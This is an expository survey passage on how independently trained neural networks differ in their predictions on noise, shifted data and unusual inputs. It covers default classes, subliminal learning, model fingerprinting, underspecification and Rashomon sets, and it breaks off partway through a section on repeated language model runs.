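Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for naming each class in a photograph or for abstaining. The reward was 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a network predicts the same rewards for every photograph, its best choice is to abstain, because the expected reward for naming any of the ten classes is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. The networks abstained more often as the researchers added noise to the photographs. Copies trained this way should therefore agree on very noisy images, but the experiment measured how often networks abstained,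 not how often two of them made the same choice.

Some inputs move a network's predictions away from the constant. Adversarial digits did this and produced larger internal signals than ordinary digits. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions approached the constant if the photographs were blurred but moved away from it if they contained isolated bright and dark pixels. The network predicted higher ages for the photographs with these pixels, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

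Inputs can be far from the data in ways that have opposite effects on confidence, so reversion to a constant is compatible with growing confidence along a ray. Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two by pointing out that probabilities can't grow without limit, that many networks rescale their internal signals, and that high-dimensional inputs tend to lose their signal. The limit on probabilities explains only part of it, because Hein and colleagues' classifiers came very close to a probability of 1, which is within the limit. The inputs also differ, since multiplying an image by 8 enlarges its internal signal, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly made images less familiar without making them much larger.

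### Nearly constant over most of the pixel cube

If each of n pixel values lies between 0 and 1, the possible images fill an n-dimensional cube. Somepalli and colleagues argue that a smooth network must give almost the same output throughout most of this cube. Their Lemma 2.1 concerns a single output f between 0 and 1, such as the probability of "frog", and assumes that for any two images x and y

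|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) ‖x − y‖.

In other words, changing every pixel by at most r changes the output by at most Lr. Let f̄ be the median output over the cube. Then for an image of uniformly random pixels, f(x) is within t of f̄ with probability at least

1 − L e^(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

At least half the cube has outputs no higher than the median. In many dimensions, nearly every other point is close to that half compared with the size of the cube, so a smooth output can't rise far above the median at those points. The same reasoning, applied to the half with outputs no lower than the median, shows that the output rarely falls far below it.

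For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the formula gives a lower bound of about 92% when L = 10 and t = 0.1. The last line of the proof in Somepalli and colleagues' supplement has an exponent half as large, which gives 78%. The argument supports a bound of about 84%, which comes from applying the underlying geometric inequality directly.

Trained networks are probably not this smooth. With L = 10, a change of length 0.25 can alter a probability by at most 0.045. Yet for an ordinary ResNet-50, Paiton and colleagues found a decision boundary within that distance of nearly all the CIFAR-10 photographs they tested. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, another class can overtake it only after that probability falls to 0.5 or less. For that to happen within 0.25, L must be at least about 100, and the lemma then guarantees nothing.

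The lemma applies only if the condition holds throughout the cube, but photographs occupy very little of it, and a network might be smoother around noise than around photographs. When Hein and colleagues searched around blurred noise, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 raised the MNIST network's average confidence from 46.3% to almost 100%. L must therefore be at least 1.8, and could still be 10.

Even where the condition holds, the predicted class can change while the output stays nearly constant. For example, if the median probabilities of "bird" and "frog" are 0.45 and 0.40, changes of up to 0.1 can put either class ahead. Finding out what real networks do requires looking at their predictions.

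### Different default classes

Somepalli and colleagues mapped decision regions on planes through three images of random pixels, as they had done with photographs. The regions were large and uniform. Their DenseNet, a convolutional network, classified all such images as "bird", while their ViT classified them as "frog" or "automobile". Photographs with shuffled pixels gave similar results, with each network predicting only a few classes.

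The DenseNet and the ViT therefore disagree on essentially all these random images, although neither has many boundaries among them. Similarly, a fruit rule that switches back to "plum" at 5,000 grams has only one more boundary than the basic rule, but the two disagree about every fruit above that weight. So the number of boundaries in a region is a poor guide to how much two networks disagree there.

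Convolutional networks can also have different default classes. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 100 images of Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the photographs. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports these answers:

| Network | "Cat" | "Bird" |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet40 | 100% | 0% |
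| PyramidNet110 | 95% | 5% |
| DiaResNet164 | 77% | 23% |
| ResNet56 | 0% | 100% |

DenseNet40 and PyramidNet110 predict different classes for 5 of the 100 images, while DenseNet40 and ResNet56 differ on all 100. DenseNet40 predicted "cat" where Somepalli and colleagues' DenseNet predicted "bird", but their network was deeper and they tested it on uniform noise. The comparison includes only one network of each kind, so it can't separate the effects of random seed and architecture.

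*What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) offers more direct evidence about seeds. A CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all random-noise images as "bird". Retraining it from different initial weights and trying other architectures, such as VGG-16, gave the same result. A network trained only on cats and dogs labelled all the noise "cat". If each seed had led to one of the ten classes at random, different seeds would have favoured different classes. The consistent result suggests that the training data or the training procedure favours "bird", but the paper's proposed reasons, such as noisy backgrounds in the bird photographs, are guesses.

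A network with more classes may not default to a single class on noise, even if its predictions are very uneven. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet assigned a million noise patterns to roughly half of the 1,000 classes and none to the rest. These patterns had more structure than independent random pixels, and at 32 by 32 pixels they were much smaller than the network's training images.

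### Disagreement in recent ensembles

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 do not show a simple increase in disagreement between networks as inputs get further from the data. The clearest increase is among Zamyatin and colleagues' ResNet-18 copies.

Rocha and colleagues' radial chirp also produced more disagreement farther from the data. Six networks disagreed by 0.78 on the distant inputs whose answers the exact rule could recover, and by 0.57 on the other distant inputs, which were closer to the data on average. The average error was above 4 in both groups, although the true wave stays between −1 and 1. Disagreement therefore gave some indication of distance, but it understated the error and did not show which answers the data left undetermined.

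By contrast, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained graph neural networks computed nearly the same function, even on shifted data, despite having different weights. These networks make predictions about linked items, such as sensors on connected roads. Where the shift increased the networks' errors, averaging their predictions improved the quality of the predicted probabilities by less than 3%, because those predictions differed so little.

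None of these three experiments used images of pure noise. Attri and Guth's networks disagreed strongly about new noise images, but they had trained on noise instead of photographs. The default class is still the best evidence on ordinary classifiers, and it suggests that copies of one architecture can agree about noise even though they disagree about images of house numbers.

### A student that learns digits from noise

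Networks that agree on the class can still differ in their exact outputs. In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that these outputs can carry information tied to a network's initial weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*.

The network has ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher learns to classify digits, and its training loss ignores the extra outputs. A student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to reproduce the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. It never trains on a digit, a label or the teacher's ten digit outputs. Even so, students classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average, against about 10% by chance, with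 individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

The shared start is essential. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran a version with a smaller network:

| Student | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different initial weights | 9.52% |
| No training on the teacher's outputs | 8.37% |
| Same initial weights, but training changes only the layer that produces the extra outputs | 8.37% |
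| Same initial weights, but training changes only the layers before the outputs | 73.11% |

The digit outputs and the extra outputs depend on the same earlier layers, so changing those layers to match the extra outputs also changes the digit outputs. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), training only the biases left accuracy near chance, so the transfer depends on the weights between layers.

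A short calculation shows why the student moves towards the teacher. Let Δ be the change in weights that training gave the teacher, and let g be the gradient of one extra output on a noise image with respect to the weights. If Δ is small, the teacher's output exceeds the student's by about g·Δ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by η(g·Δ)g, where η is the learning rate. The component of this step along Δ is proportional to

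Δ · η(g·Δ)g = η(g·Δ)²,

which is never negative. So the first step moves the student towards the teacher's weights or at right angles to that direction, whatever the image shows. Two independent initialisations are too far apart for this approximation, and their hidden units do not correspond. Matching the outputs then gives the student no particular reason to learn digits.

Noise worked better than real digits as training images for the student. Li and colleagues attribute this to the noise's greater variety, since digits vary in fewer directions and activate a narrower set of features. The student learned little or nothing from images of a single constant value.

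Training steps push the student weakly but persistently towards recognising digits. Kitkana and Arora compared each step with the direction that would most reduce the student's error on digits. The two were almost at right angles on average, but they were positively aligned in 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part of each step that aligned with that direction, accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, but the student still matched the teacher's extra outputs on noise about as well as before. Two students can therefore match the teacher about equally well on noise but differ greatly on digits.

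Pedro Domingos proved that, for gradient descent with very small steps, a network's trained output at an input x is its initial output at x plus a sum of corrections from the training examples. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* extends this theorem to the random batches of ordinary training. Each correction depends on how similar the gradients at x and at the training example were during training. If they were nearly perpendicular, the example hardly changed the output at x. So when the gradients at a noise image are nearly perpendicular to those at every training image, much of the initial output remains, which helps explain why traces of the initial weights persist after training.

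The student experiment does not measure how often classifiers disagree on noise. The teacher's extra outputs had no training target, so they probably retain more of the random initialisation than its digit outputs do. The student also matched exact numerical outputs, which contain far more information than a class label. Two networks can both label a noise image "bird" even though the probabilities they assign still depend on their initial weights.

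## Identifying a model by its answers to unusual inputs

A company that suspects someone of copying its classifier can test the suspect on inputs where separately trained networks tend to differ. Suppose the company's network labels a slightly altered photograph of a cat "dog". If the suspect network also answers "dog", that proves little, but the same result on 50 such photographs would be hard to explain without copying. Researchers call this technique model fingerprinting. A fingerprint is an input together with the answer that the owner's network gives, and the owner can check it without seeing the suspect's weights. (In this section, a copy is a duplicate of the trained network, not a network retrained from another seed.)

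A fingerprint has to be unique, meaning that independently trained networks answer differently from the owner's model, and robust, meaning that an altered copy of the model still gives the same answer as the original. Common alterations are fine-tuning, which trains the copy a little further, and pruning, which removes its smallest weights.

If independent networks agreed on every input, fingerprinting would wrongly identify them all as copies, so its error rates are evidence of how much independent networks differ. Fingerprinting accuracy is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy matches more fingerprints than a randomly chosen independent network does. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

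The AUC can be high even if copies match only modestly more fingerprints than independent networks do, because the owner combines many fingerprints. If copies match 60 of 100 fingerprints on average, independent networks match 40, and the outcomes for different fingerprints are independent, the AUC is 0.998. The inputs come from a deliberate search, as controversial stimuli do, so the AUC does not show how often networks differ in general.

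### How far to go past the boundary

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, start from training photographs that the owner's network classifies very confidently, because independent networks probably classify them correctly too. They find the smallest change δ that brings a photograph to the decision boundary of the owner's network, then multiply it by a factor τ greater than 1 to go past the boundary. The altered photograph is the fingerprint. If τ is too small, fine-tuning can shift the boundary past the fingerprint. If τ is too large, the fingerprint may also cross other networks' boundaries, as adversarial examples made with large changes often do.

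They express this conflict as two limits on τ:

1 + 2ε/(c‖δ‖) < τ < m/(2L‖δ‖).

The lower limit makes the fingerprint robust to alterations. At the fingerprint, the new class's lead over the original one is about (τ − 1)c‖δ‖, where c is how steeply that lead grows at the boundary. An alteration changes any class score there by at most ε. It can lower one score by ε and raise the other by ε, so the lead has to exceed 2ε.

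The upper limit ensures uniqueness. Here m is the correct class's smallest lead across the independent networks on the original photograph, and L is the fastest rate at which those networks' scores change between the photograph and the fingerprint. The lead in each network can fall by at most 2Lτ‖δ‖, so below the upper limit they all still assign the fingerprint to the original class.

For example, if ‖δ‖ = 0.2, c = L = 10, m = 8 and ε = 0.3, then τ has to be between 1.3 and 2. If heavier fine-tuning raises ε to 1.2, the lower limit becomes 2.2 and no value of τ works.

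Yang and colleagues estimated m and L from six independent networks. When the estimates were close to the worst case, no CIFAR-10 photograph produced a valid fingerprint. With medians, 56 did, but the limits then no longer guarantee that every independent network keeps the original class. Looser estimates allowed 1,158 fingerprints but lowered the AUC from 0.957 to 0.896. The strict estimates may have produced no fingerprints only because the limits are too cautious, since they are set for an independent network whose scores change as fast as possible in the worst direction.

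*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead places fingerprints near the point where all the classes meet. Suppose the owner's network gives "dog" a probability of 40%. Near an ordinary boundary, "truck" might have 35%, so a small shift could change the answer. Near the meeting point, the other nine classes would have about 6.7% each, so "dog" would lead by 33 percentage points even though the network is no more confident in it. Each fingerprint is a group of five such images, and the method keeps the groups that best separate nine altered copies from nine independent networks.

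### Error rates

Both studies tested their fingerprints on 120 altered copies and 120 independent networks that had played no part in constructing them.

| | Yang and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures among the independent networks | 10 (7 for MNIST) | 6 |
| Other differences between them | Seed | Seed and training settings |
| AUC on CIFAR-10 | 0.957 | 0.893 |
| AUC on CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.916 |
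| AUC on MNIST | 0.963 | 0.854 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. An older method, UAP, had an AUC of 0.850 on CIFAR-10 in the first study and 0.732 in the second, so the second test was probably harder. Each AUC also pools independent networks of several architectures, so neither study separates the effect of the seed from that of the architecture.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, errors were most common when the copier used distillation, training a new network on the owner's outputs. For CIFAR-10, the AUC was 1.000 for pruned copies and 0.979 for fine-tuned ones, but only 0.756 for distilled ones. Their method correctly identified 80% of the distilled copies but also wrongly flagged 22% of the independent networks. On CIFAR-100, the AUC for distilled copies was 0.596, not far above chance. A network trained to imitate the owner's therefore often fails to reproduce the owner's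 boundary at the fingerprints. The owner's outputs on the training photographs apparently leave much of that part of the boundary undetermined, although some of the distilled networks also had a different architecture. In Geng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, however, distilled copies were easier to identify (AUC 0.927) than copies altered by adversarial training (AUC 0.758).

Yang and colleagues justify the approach by citing Somepalli and colleagues for the observation that decision boundaries are "highly model-specific", even among models trained on the same data. This overstates the finding, because ResNet-18s trained from different seeds agreed on about 84% of points in Somepalli and colleagues' maps, and the larger differences were between architectures. The finding is therefore much better evidence that the approach can distinguish a ResNet from a vision transformer than that it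 can distinguish two ResNets.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *FBI*, state without citing evidence that random variation in training keeps the decision boundaries of two otherwise identical networks from overlapping. If this means only that the boundaries don't coincide exactly, it is almost certainly true, but the gap could be tiny. Fingerprinting can work with small gaps, as long as the owner can find them and they are larger than the shifts that fine-tuning causes.

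### Ordinary photographs as fingerprints

Maho and colleagues identified classifiers from their answers to unaltered photographs, so unusual inputs aren't always necessary. They assembled more than 1,000 networks by modifying 35 ready-made ImageNet classifiers. When the unknown network is one of a known list of candidates, their procedure chooses the photograph expected to narrow the list most. It then removes every candidate whose answer differs from the unknown network's, and repeats. If five of 12 candidates label a photograph "wolf", four "husky" and three "coyote", one answer leaves at most five candidates. The procedure identified many networks with fewer than three photographs.

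The photographs came from the same distribution as the training data, so the networks differ near the data as well as far from it. ImageNet's 1,000 classes give classifiers many ways to disagree, and typical classifiers label only 70% to 85% of the photographs correctly. The 35 original classifiers were not retrained versions of one network, so the result does not isolate the effect of the random seed.

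Yang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. AKH, whose fingerprints are inputs that the owner's network gets wrong, had an AUC of 0.723. IPGuard, which searches for inputs close to the boundary, had about the same AUC, 0.715.

Even the errors that an owner's network makes on ordinary photographs should help distinguish it from networks that differ only in their seed. Somepalli and colleagues' ResNet-18s each mislabelled 4.7% of test photographs and disagreed with each other on 4.04%, so two of them can give the same wrong answer on at most 2.68%. A network retrained with a different seed would therefore repeat at most 57% of the original's errors, while an exact copy would repeat all of them.

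### Two networks that differ only in their seed

*What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a much better controlled comparison. Two networks with the same architecture and training data, but different seeds, learned to predict the energy of small molecules in QM9, a standard collection, from the coordinates of their atoms. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, but the networks' design does not enforce this, so rotation usually changes their predictions.

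For a given molecule, some rotations leave a network's prediction unchanged. Three numbers describe a rotation, and keeping the prediction fixed imposes one equation on them, so these rotations typically form a two-dimensional surface. Bradshaw found points on this surface by starting with an approximate solution and correcting it step by step. These rotations changed the first network's predictions by a median of about two trillionths of an electronvolt, but changed the second network's by a median of 401 electronvolts, about as much as random rotations did.

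In 1,000 simulated checks, a rotation passed if it changed a prediction by less than 0.01 electronvolts. Rotations found on the first network passed on that network 99.2% of the time and on the second 3.1% of the time. Rotations found on the second network passed on that network 99.5% of the time and on the first 3.4% of the time. Excluding rotations of less than 20 degrees removed the few that passed on the other network.

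The pass rate of about 3% may overstate how different the networks are, because the tolerance was so strict. Even a rotation that changed the second network's prediction by one electronvolt would have failed, although the networks' average errors on test molecules were about 336 and 338. The median change of 401 is better evidence of a substantial difference, but it is close to the size of those errors. The difference also depends on the architecture. Two networks designed to ignore rotation would pass every check, whatever their seeds, so this method could not distinguish them.

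### Why exact outputs reveal more than classes

Bradshaw repeated the test with two classifiers of handwritten digits drawn on a sphere. The classifiers were trained similarly but may have differed in more than their random seed. Rotations that left one network's predicted class unchanged also left the other's unchanged 76% of the time, compared with 11% for random rotations. Bradshaw then used the difference between two class scores instead of the predicted class.

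| What has to stay the same | Passes on the same network | Passes on the other network |
|---|---|---|
| The difference between two scores, to within 1 | 94.1% | 14.7% |
| The difference between two scores, to within 0.1 | 44.0% | 1.4% |

Two networks are more likely to agree on a predicted class than on an exact output because each class covers a region of inputs, and the two networks' regions can overlap heavily. A network gives a particular exact output only on a surface. In the three-dimensional space of rotations, two networks' surfaces typically meet along curves, so a point chosen on one almost never lies on the other.

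The two runs of the linear classifier worked by hand show the same effect. Run B puts 70.5% of the directions that run A puts in class +1 in the same class. But the training example (1, 0) is the only input for which both runs output exactly 1. The seed caused the same difference in weights in both comparisons, but most of that difference doesn't show in the predicted class.

This sensitivity is a disadvantage once a copier alters the network. Bradshaw tested unaltered networks, and even light fine-tuning would probably change a prediction by more than 0.01 electronvolts. In *LiteGuard*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested altered copies on several tasks and found that numerical outputs were not consistently easier to fingerprint. The AUC was 0.936 for classifying CIFAR-100 photographs, 0.902 for predicting a property of proteins and 0.803 for predicting a property of QM9 molecules. The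 independent networks could differ in architecture as well as seed.

### Image generators trained from four seeds

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, also trained four diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, data and training schedule, varying only the seed. Each training photograph had its own code, made from its class and its number in the dataset, which was given to the generator to specify the picture. A generator starts from random noise, so the same code normally produces a different picture each time. For some codes, however, the generator produced nearly the same picture from four different samples of noise.

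The researchers chose the four codes with the least variation for each generator and tried each set on all four generators. Each set produced a clear match only on the generator it was chosen for. Unequal exposure to the photographs can't explain this, because all four generators trained on the same 500 photographs about ten times as often as on the rest.

These codes belong to training photographs, so the seed can affect how a network handles inputs it was trained on, as well as inputs in regions without training data. But the experiment had only four generators. The researchers also picked the most extreme codes for each, so some weakening on the other generators was to be expected.

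### Rare prompts for language models

In *RAFP*, Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025) identify language models using prompts that hardly anyone would write. They begin a prompt with random tokens (words or pieces of words) and continue it with tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. They record the model's response, then adjust the prompt to make that response more likely. The final prompt is gibberish in a mixture of languages and scripts.

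Fine-tuning should hardly affect the responses to such prompts, for much the same reason that Katzir and Elovici gave in the case of sparse training data. Tsai and colleagues support this with a limit on how much one step of fine-tuning can change the log-probability of the recorded response. With probability at least 1 − δ, the change is at most

ηG²[ρ + (1 − ρ)√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)],

plus a term proportional to η². Here δ is the chance that the limit fails, η is the learning rate, G is the greatest possible length of a gradient, ρ is the share of rare prompts in the fine-tuning data, and n is the number of examples in the step.

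This is limited support. With no rare prompts in the data, 128 examples per step and δ = 0.05, the limit is still 24% of ηG², the largest change that a step could cause if every gradient pointed the same way. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and their effects could add up. The proof also assumes most of what it needs to establish, which is that the gradients from ordinary prompts cancel out, on average, along the direction that affects the fingerprint.

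The experiments give stronger evidence of robustness. Between 20% and 100% of the fingerprints produced the recorded response on nine published models derived from Llama 2 7B, and none did on five unrelated models. The unrelated models came from other model families, so this does not show what changing only the seed would do. A match also requires reproducing a particular piece of text, which an unrelated model would rarely do by chance even if it behaved similarly in other ways.

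Tsai and colleagues also tested whether a filter could block the fingerprints. They set it to reject prompts less natural than 95% of a sample of real ones, and it rejected every fingerprint. When they adjusted the search to favour more natural prompts, the filter rejected only 20%, but the share that still worked after fine-tuning fell from 100% to 80%. A stronger preference for natural text reduced that share to 60%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning has less effect on behaviour far from its data. But fewer of the more natural prompts worked even on the original model (90%, down from 100%), so fine-tuning doesn't account for the whole loss.

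## Models that match on the test set and differ on shifted data

People often use neural networks on inputs that the training data covered poorly, such as scans from a new hospital. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models can behave very differently in new conditions, even though developers often treat them as equivalent.

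"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet from different random seeds. Their accuracy was almost the same on ordinary test photographs but varied much more on some kinds of artificially corrupted photographs. The paper also reports similar differences between seeds in medical networks, including one tested on retinal images from a kind of camera missing from its training data.

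The Camelyon17 benchmark tests whether a model can tell tumours from normal tissue in images from hospitals that supplied no training images. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) recounts that the benchmark's creators trained one architecture from ten seeds and that its accuracy on new hospitals varied widely. Training methods designed for such shifts don't necessarily help. One of them, DANN, averaged 68.4% on the test hospitals with a standard deviation of 9.2 points, so runs one standard deviation below and above the average would score about 59% and 78%.

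Seeds can also affect comparisons on an ordinary test set. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collects results from medical studies that had repeated their training, and takes a standard deviation of one percentage point between seeds as typical. If two methods each vary by that much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Under the paper's model, a method that leads by one point has about a 24% chance of being worse, even with an unlimited number of test images.

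### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran the best-known experiment on language, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, an early language model already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned 100 copies of it on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

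All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's held-out pairs, and two copies agreed on the label for 93.1% of pairs on average. All the copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526.

The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share many words. The copies' scores varied most on the group of pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the first does not imply the second. The table shows their accuracy on five kinds of pair from this group, with new examples of each. Guessing would score 50%.

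| Kind of pair | First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | The nurse thanked the pilot. | The pilot thanked the nurse. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse by the pilot thanked the singers. | The singers thanked the pilot. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The nurse thanked the pilot who the singers met. | The pilot thanked the singers. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
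| Conjunction | The nurse thanked the pilot and the singer. | The pilot thanked the singer. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the pilot. | The nurse thanked the pilot. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

HANS has only two possible answers, "implied" and "not implied", so the copy that scored 0% on swapped sentences and the copy that scored 66.2% must disagree on about 66% of them. This is the most extreme pair, but 66% is far above the average disagreement of 6.9% on MNLI. On passives, no copy scored above 4%, so any two copies disagree on at most 8% of the examples and nearly always give the same wrong answer.

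### Examples that decide between two rules

A copy could do well on MNLI by learning what the sentences mean, or by answering "implied" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Shortcut | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse thanked the pilot at noon. | The nurse thanked the pilot. | Implied | Implied |
| The nurse thanked the pilot. | The singer slept. | Not implied | Not implied |
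| The nurse thanked the pilot. | The pilot thanked the nurse. | Implied | Not implied |

Only the third pair distinguishes the two rules. If the training data contain few pairs like it, both rules fit about equally well, and the random choices in training can influence which one a copy follows, though most copies evidently learned something in between. MNLI's held-out set does include some pairs with high overlap and no implication, and McCoy and colleagues found a few that all 100 copies got wrong.

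McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can stop at many equally attractive points, and that small random differences determine which one a copy reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. They found that the copies that did relatively well on the overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins, regions of low training error separated by higher error.

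A lack of examples that distinguish two rules is a different problem from the emptiness of pixel space. MNLI has plenty of ordinary sentences like "The pilot thanked the nurse". Adding a million sentence pairs on which the two rules agree would fill in more of the input space but wouldn't help decide between the rules. A few pairs on which they disagree might be enough, as the single example (1, 1) was for the linear classifier. CIFAR-10's training photographs leave nearly all of pixel space empty, but they evidently determine most of what matters for classifying the test photographs, since two ResNet-18s agree on about 96% of those.

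Networks trained from different seeds can still generalise alike when the training data has no examples that distinguish between two rules. McCoy and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with six kinds of network and an artificial training set that two rules fitted equally well. Some kinds of network generalised the same way in every run, while in others some runs mostly followed one rule and some the other. The data were equally ambiguous for all six, so the difference must have come from the networks' implicit bias.

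### Training models to be different

Teney and colleagues built a more extreme case of ambiguous data. Each picture was a collage of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, a vehicle and an item of clothing. In the training set, all four always matched the label, so a network could have used any of them. Eight networks with different initial weights all relied on the handwritten digit, because they shared a strong bias towards the easiest feature. The best scored 99.8% on test collages in which only the digit matched the label. When only the house number or only the vehicle matched, even the best scored 50%, no better than chance.

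To find the other features, the researchers added a penalty for similarity. The gradient ∇f(x) of a network's output with respect to the image gives the direction in which small changes to the image have the most effect. For each pair of networks, the penalty was the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients,

cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)),

which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular and one when they are parallel.

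The penalty did not work well by itself, because there are too many ways to satisfy it in pixel space. The networks became sensitive to different isolated pixels. Two networks can even have perpendicular gradients and make the same prediction for every natural image, if their gradients differ only in directions that lead off the data manifold. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which kept the gradients close to an estimate of the manifold.

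The table gives the accuracy of the best network on each of the four tests, averaged over the tests.

| Training | Number of networks | Average of the best accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 62.5% |
| Penalty for similarity | 8 | 63.0% |
| Penalty for similarity | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Both penalties | 8 | 76.2% |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning and combining networks | 8 | 85.4% |
| Ordinary, on collages in which only one image matches the label | – | 85.5% |

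In the last row, ordinary training used deciding examples, collages in which only the house number matched the label, and accuracy on the house-number test rose from 50% to 92.4%. The architecture could already learn house numbers, but nothing in the original training data required it to. The two penalties came close to the same average without deciding examples in training, though the researchers still needed labelled test collages to identify the best network for each test.

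With both penalties, the method worked for up to about 24 networks, matching the estimated dimension of the collages' manifold. This is expected, because a 24-dimensional surface can have at most 24 mutually perpendicular gradients at any point. Teney and colleagues also include the manifold in their definition of underspecification. Without it, they argue, virtually every model would count as severely underspecified, because natural images fill so little of pixel space.

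On Camelyon17, the researchers kept one trained network's features fixed and retrained only the final classifier. Ordinary training reached 68.4% accuracy on the test hospitals, with hardly any variation between seeds. When they trained 12 classifiers to differ along the manifold, the best reached 81.6%, so the features already contained information that the ordinary classifier did not use. However, they chose the best classifier using labels from the test hospitals, and a different one was usually best on another group of hospitals. Ranking the classifiers using labels for only 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, would have given almost the same order. A small number of examples that distinguish between models can therefore help choose among them even after training.

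### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within a stated tolerance of the best. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the error of model f on held-out data, L* is the lowest error in the model family and ε is the tolerance, then

R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}.

If the best model errs on 13% of the test set and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model that errs on at most 14% is in the set.

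The models in a large Rashomon set could all give the same answers, so the size of the set does not show how much they disagree. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured both size and disagreement on five datasets in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. For each dataset, they trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the data, or only in dropout, which switches off random units during training. They counted how many networks in each group performed within a given tolerance of the group's best. They also measured ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which at least two of those networks gave different answers.

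On the three non-image datasets, varying the initial weights generally produced the smallest Rashomon sets and the highest ambiguity. Varying the data order or dropout produced larger sets whose members agreed more, likely because all the networks in those groups started from the same weights and so ended with similar functions and similar accuracy. Different initial weights gave a wider range of accuracies, so fewer networks fell within the tolerance. The source of randomness mattered much less on the two image datasets.

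Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, though the networks' accuracies were within a few percentage points of each other. Ambiguity can be much higher than the rate at which two networks disagree. If 99 networks label a photograph "frog" and one labels it "bird", the photograph counts as ambiguous, but two randomly chosen networks disagree on it only 2% of the time.

Disagreement also tends to concentrate on particular inputs. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, compared the 50 training images that different large image models ranked as most similar to a given photograph. They trained a small network to predict how much these lists would overlap, using only one model's features. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.77 with the true overlap. Models therefore disagree predictably on some photographs, although these models differed in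 architecture and training data as well as in seed.

Labelled examples can reduce disagreement within a Rashomon set. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) repeatedly take the two models that disagree most and find the held-out examples on which they differ. They check which model does worse on those examples and correct its predictions there and on similar test inputs. This often brought disagreement close to zero with little effect on accuracy. The method can't help where there are no labelled examples, and it doesn't detect mistakes that all the models share.

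### Repeated runs of language models

McCoy and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning of BERT, which is tiny by current standards. They expected still more variation if each copy also had its own pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Researchers seldom repeat pretraining because it is expensive. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run's random seed determined both its initial weights and the order in which it saw the text.

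Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model in which the training error had suddenly jumped. The individual answers were much less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

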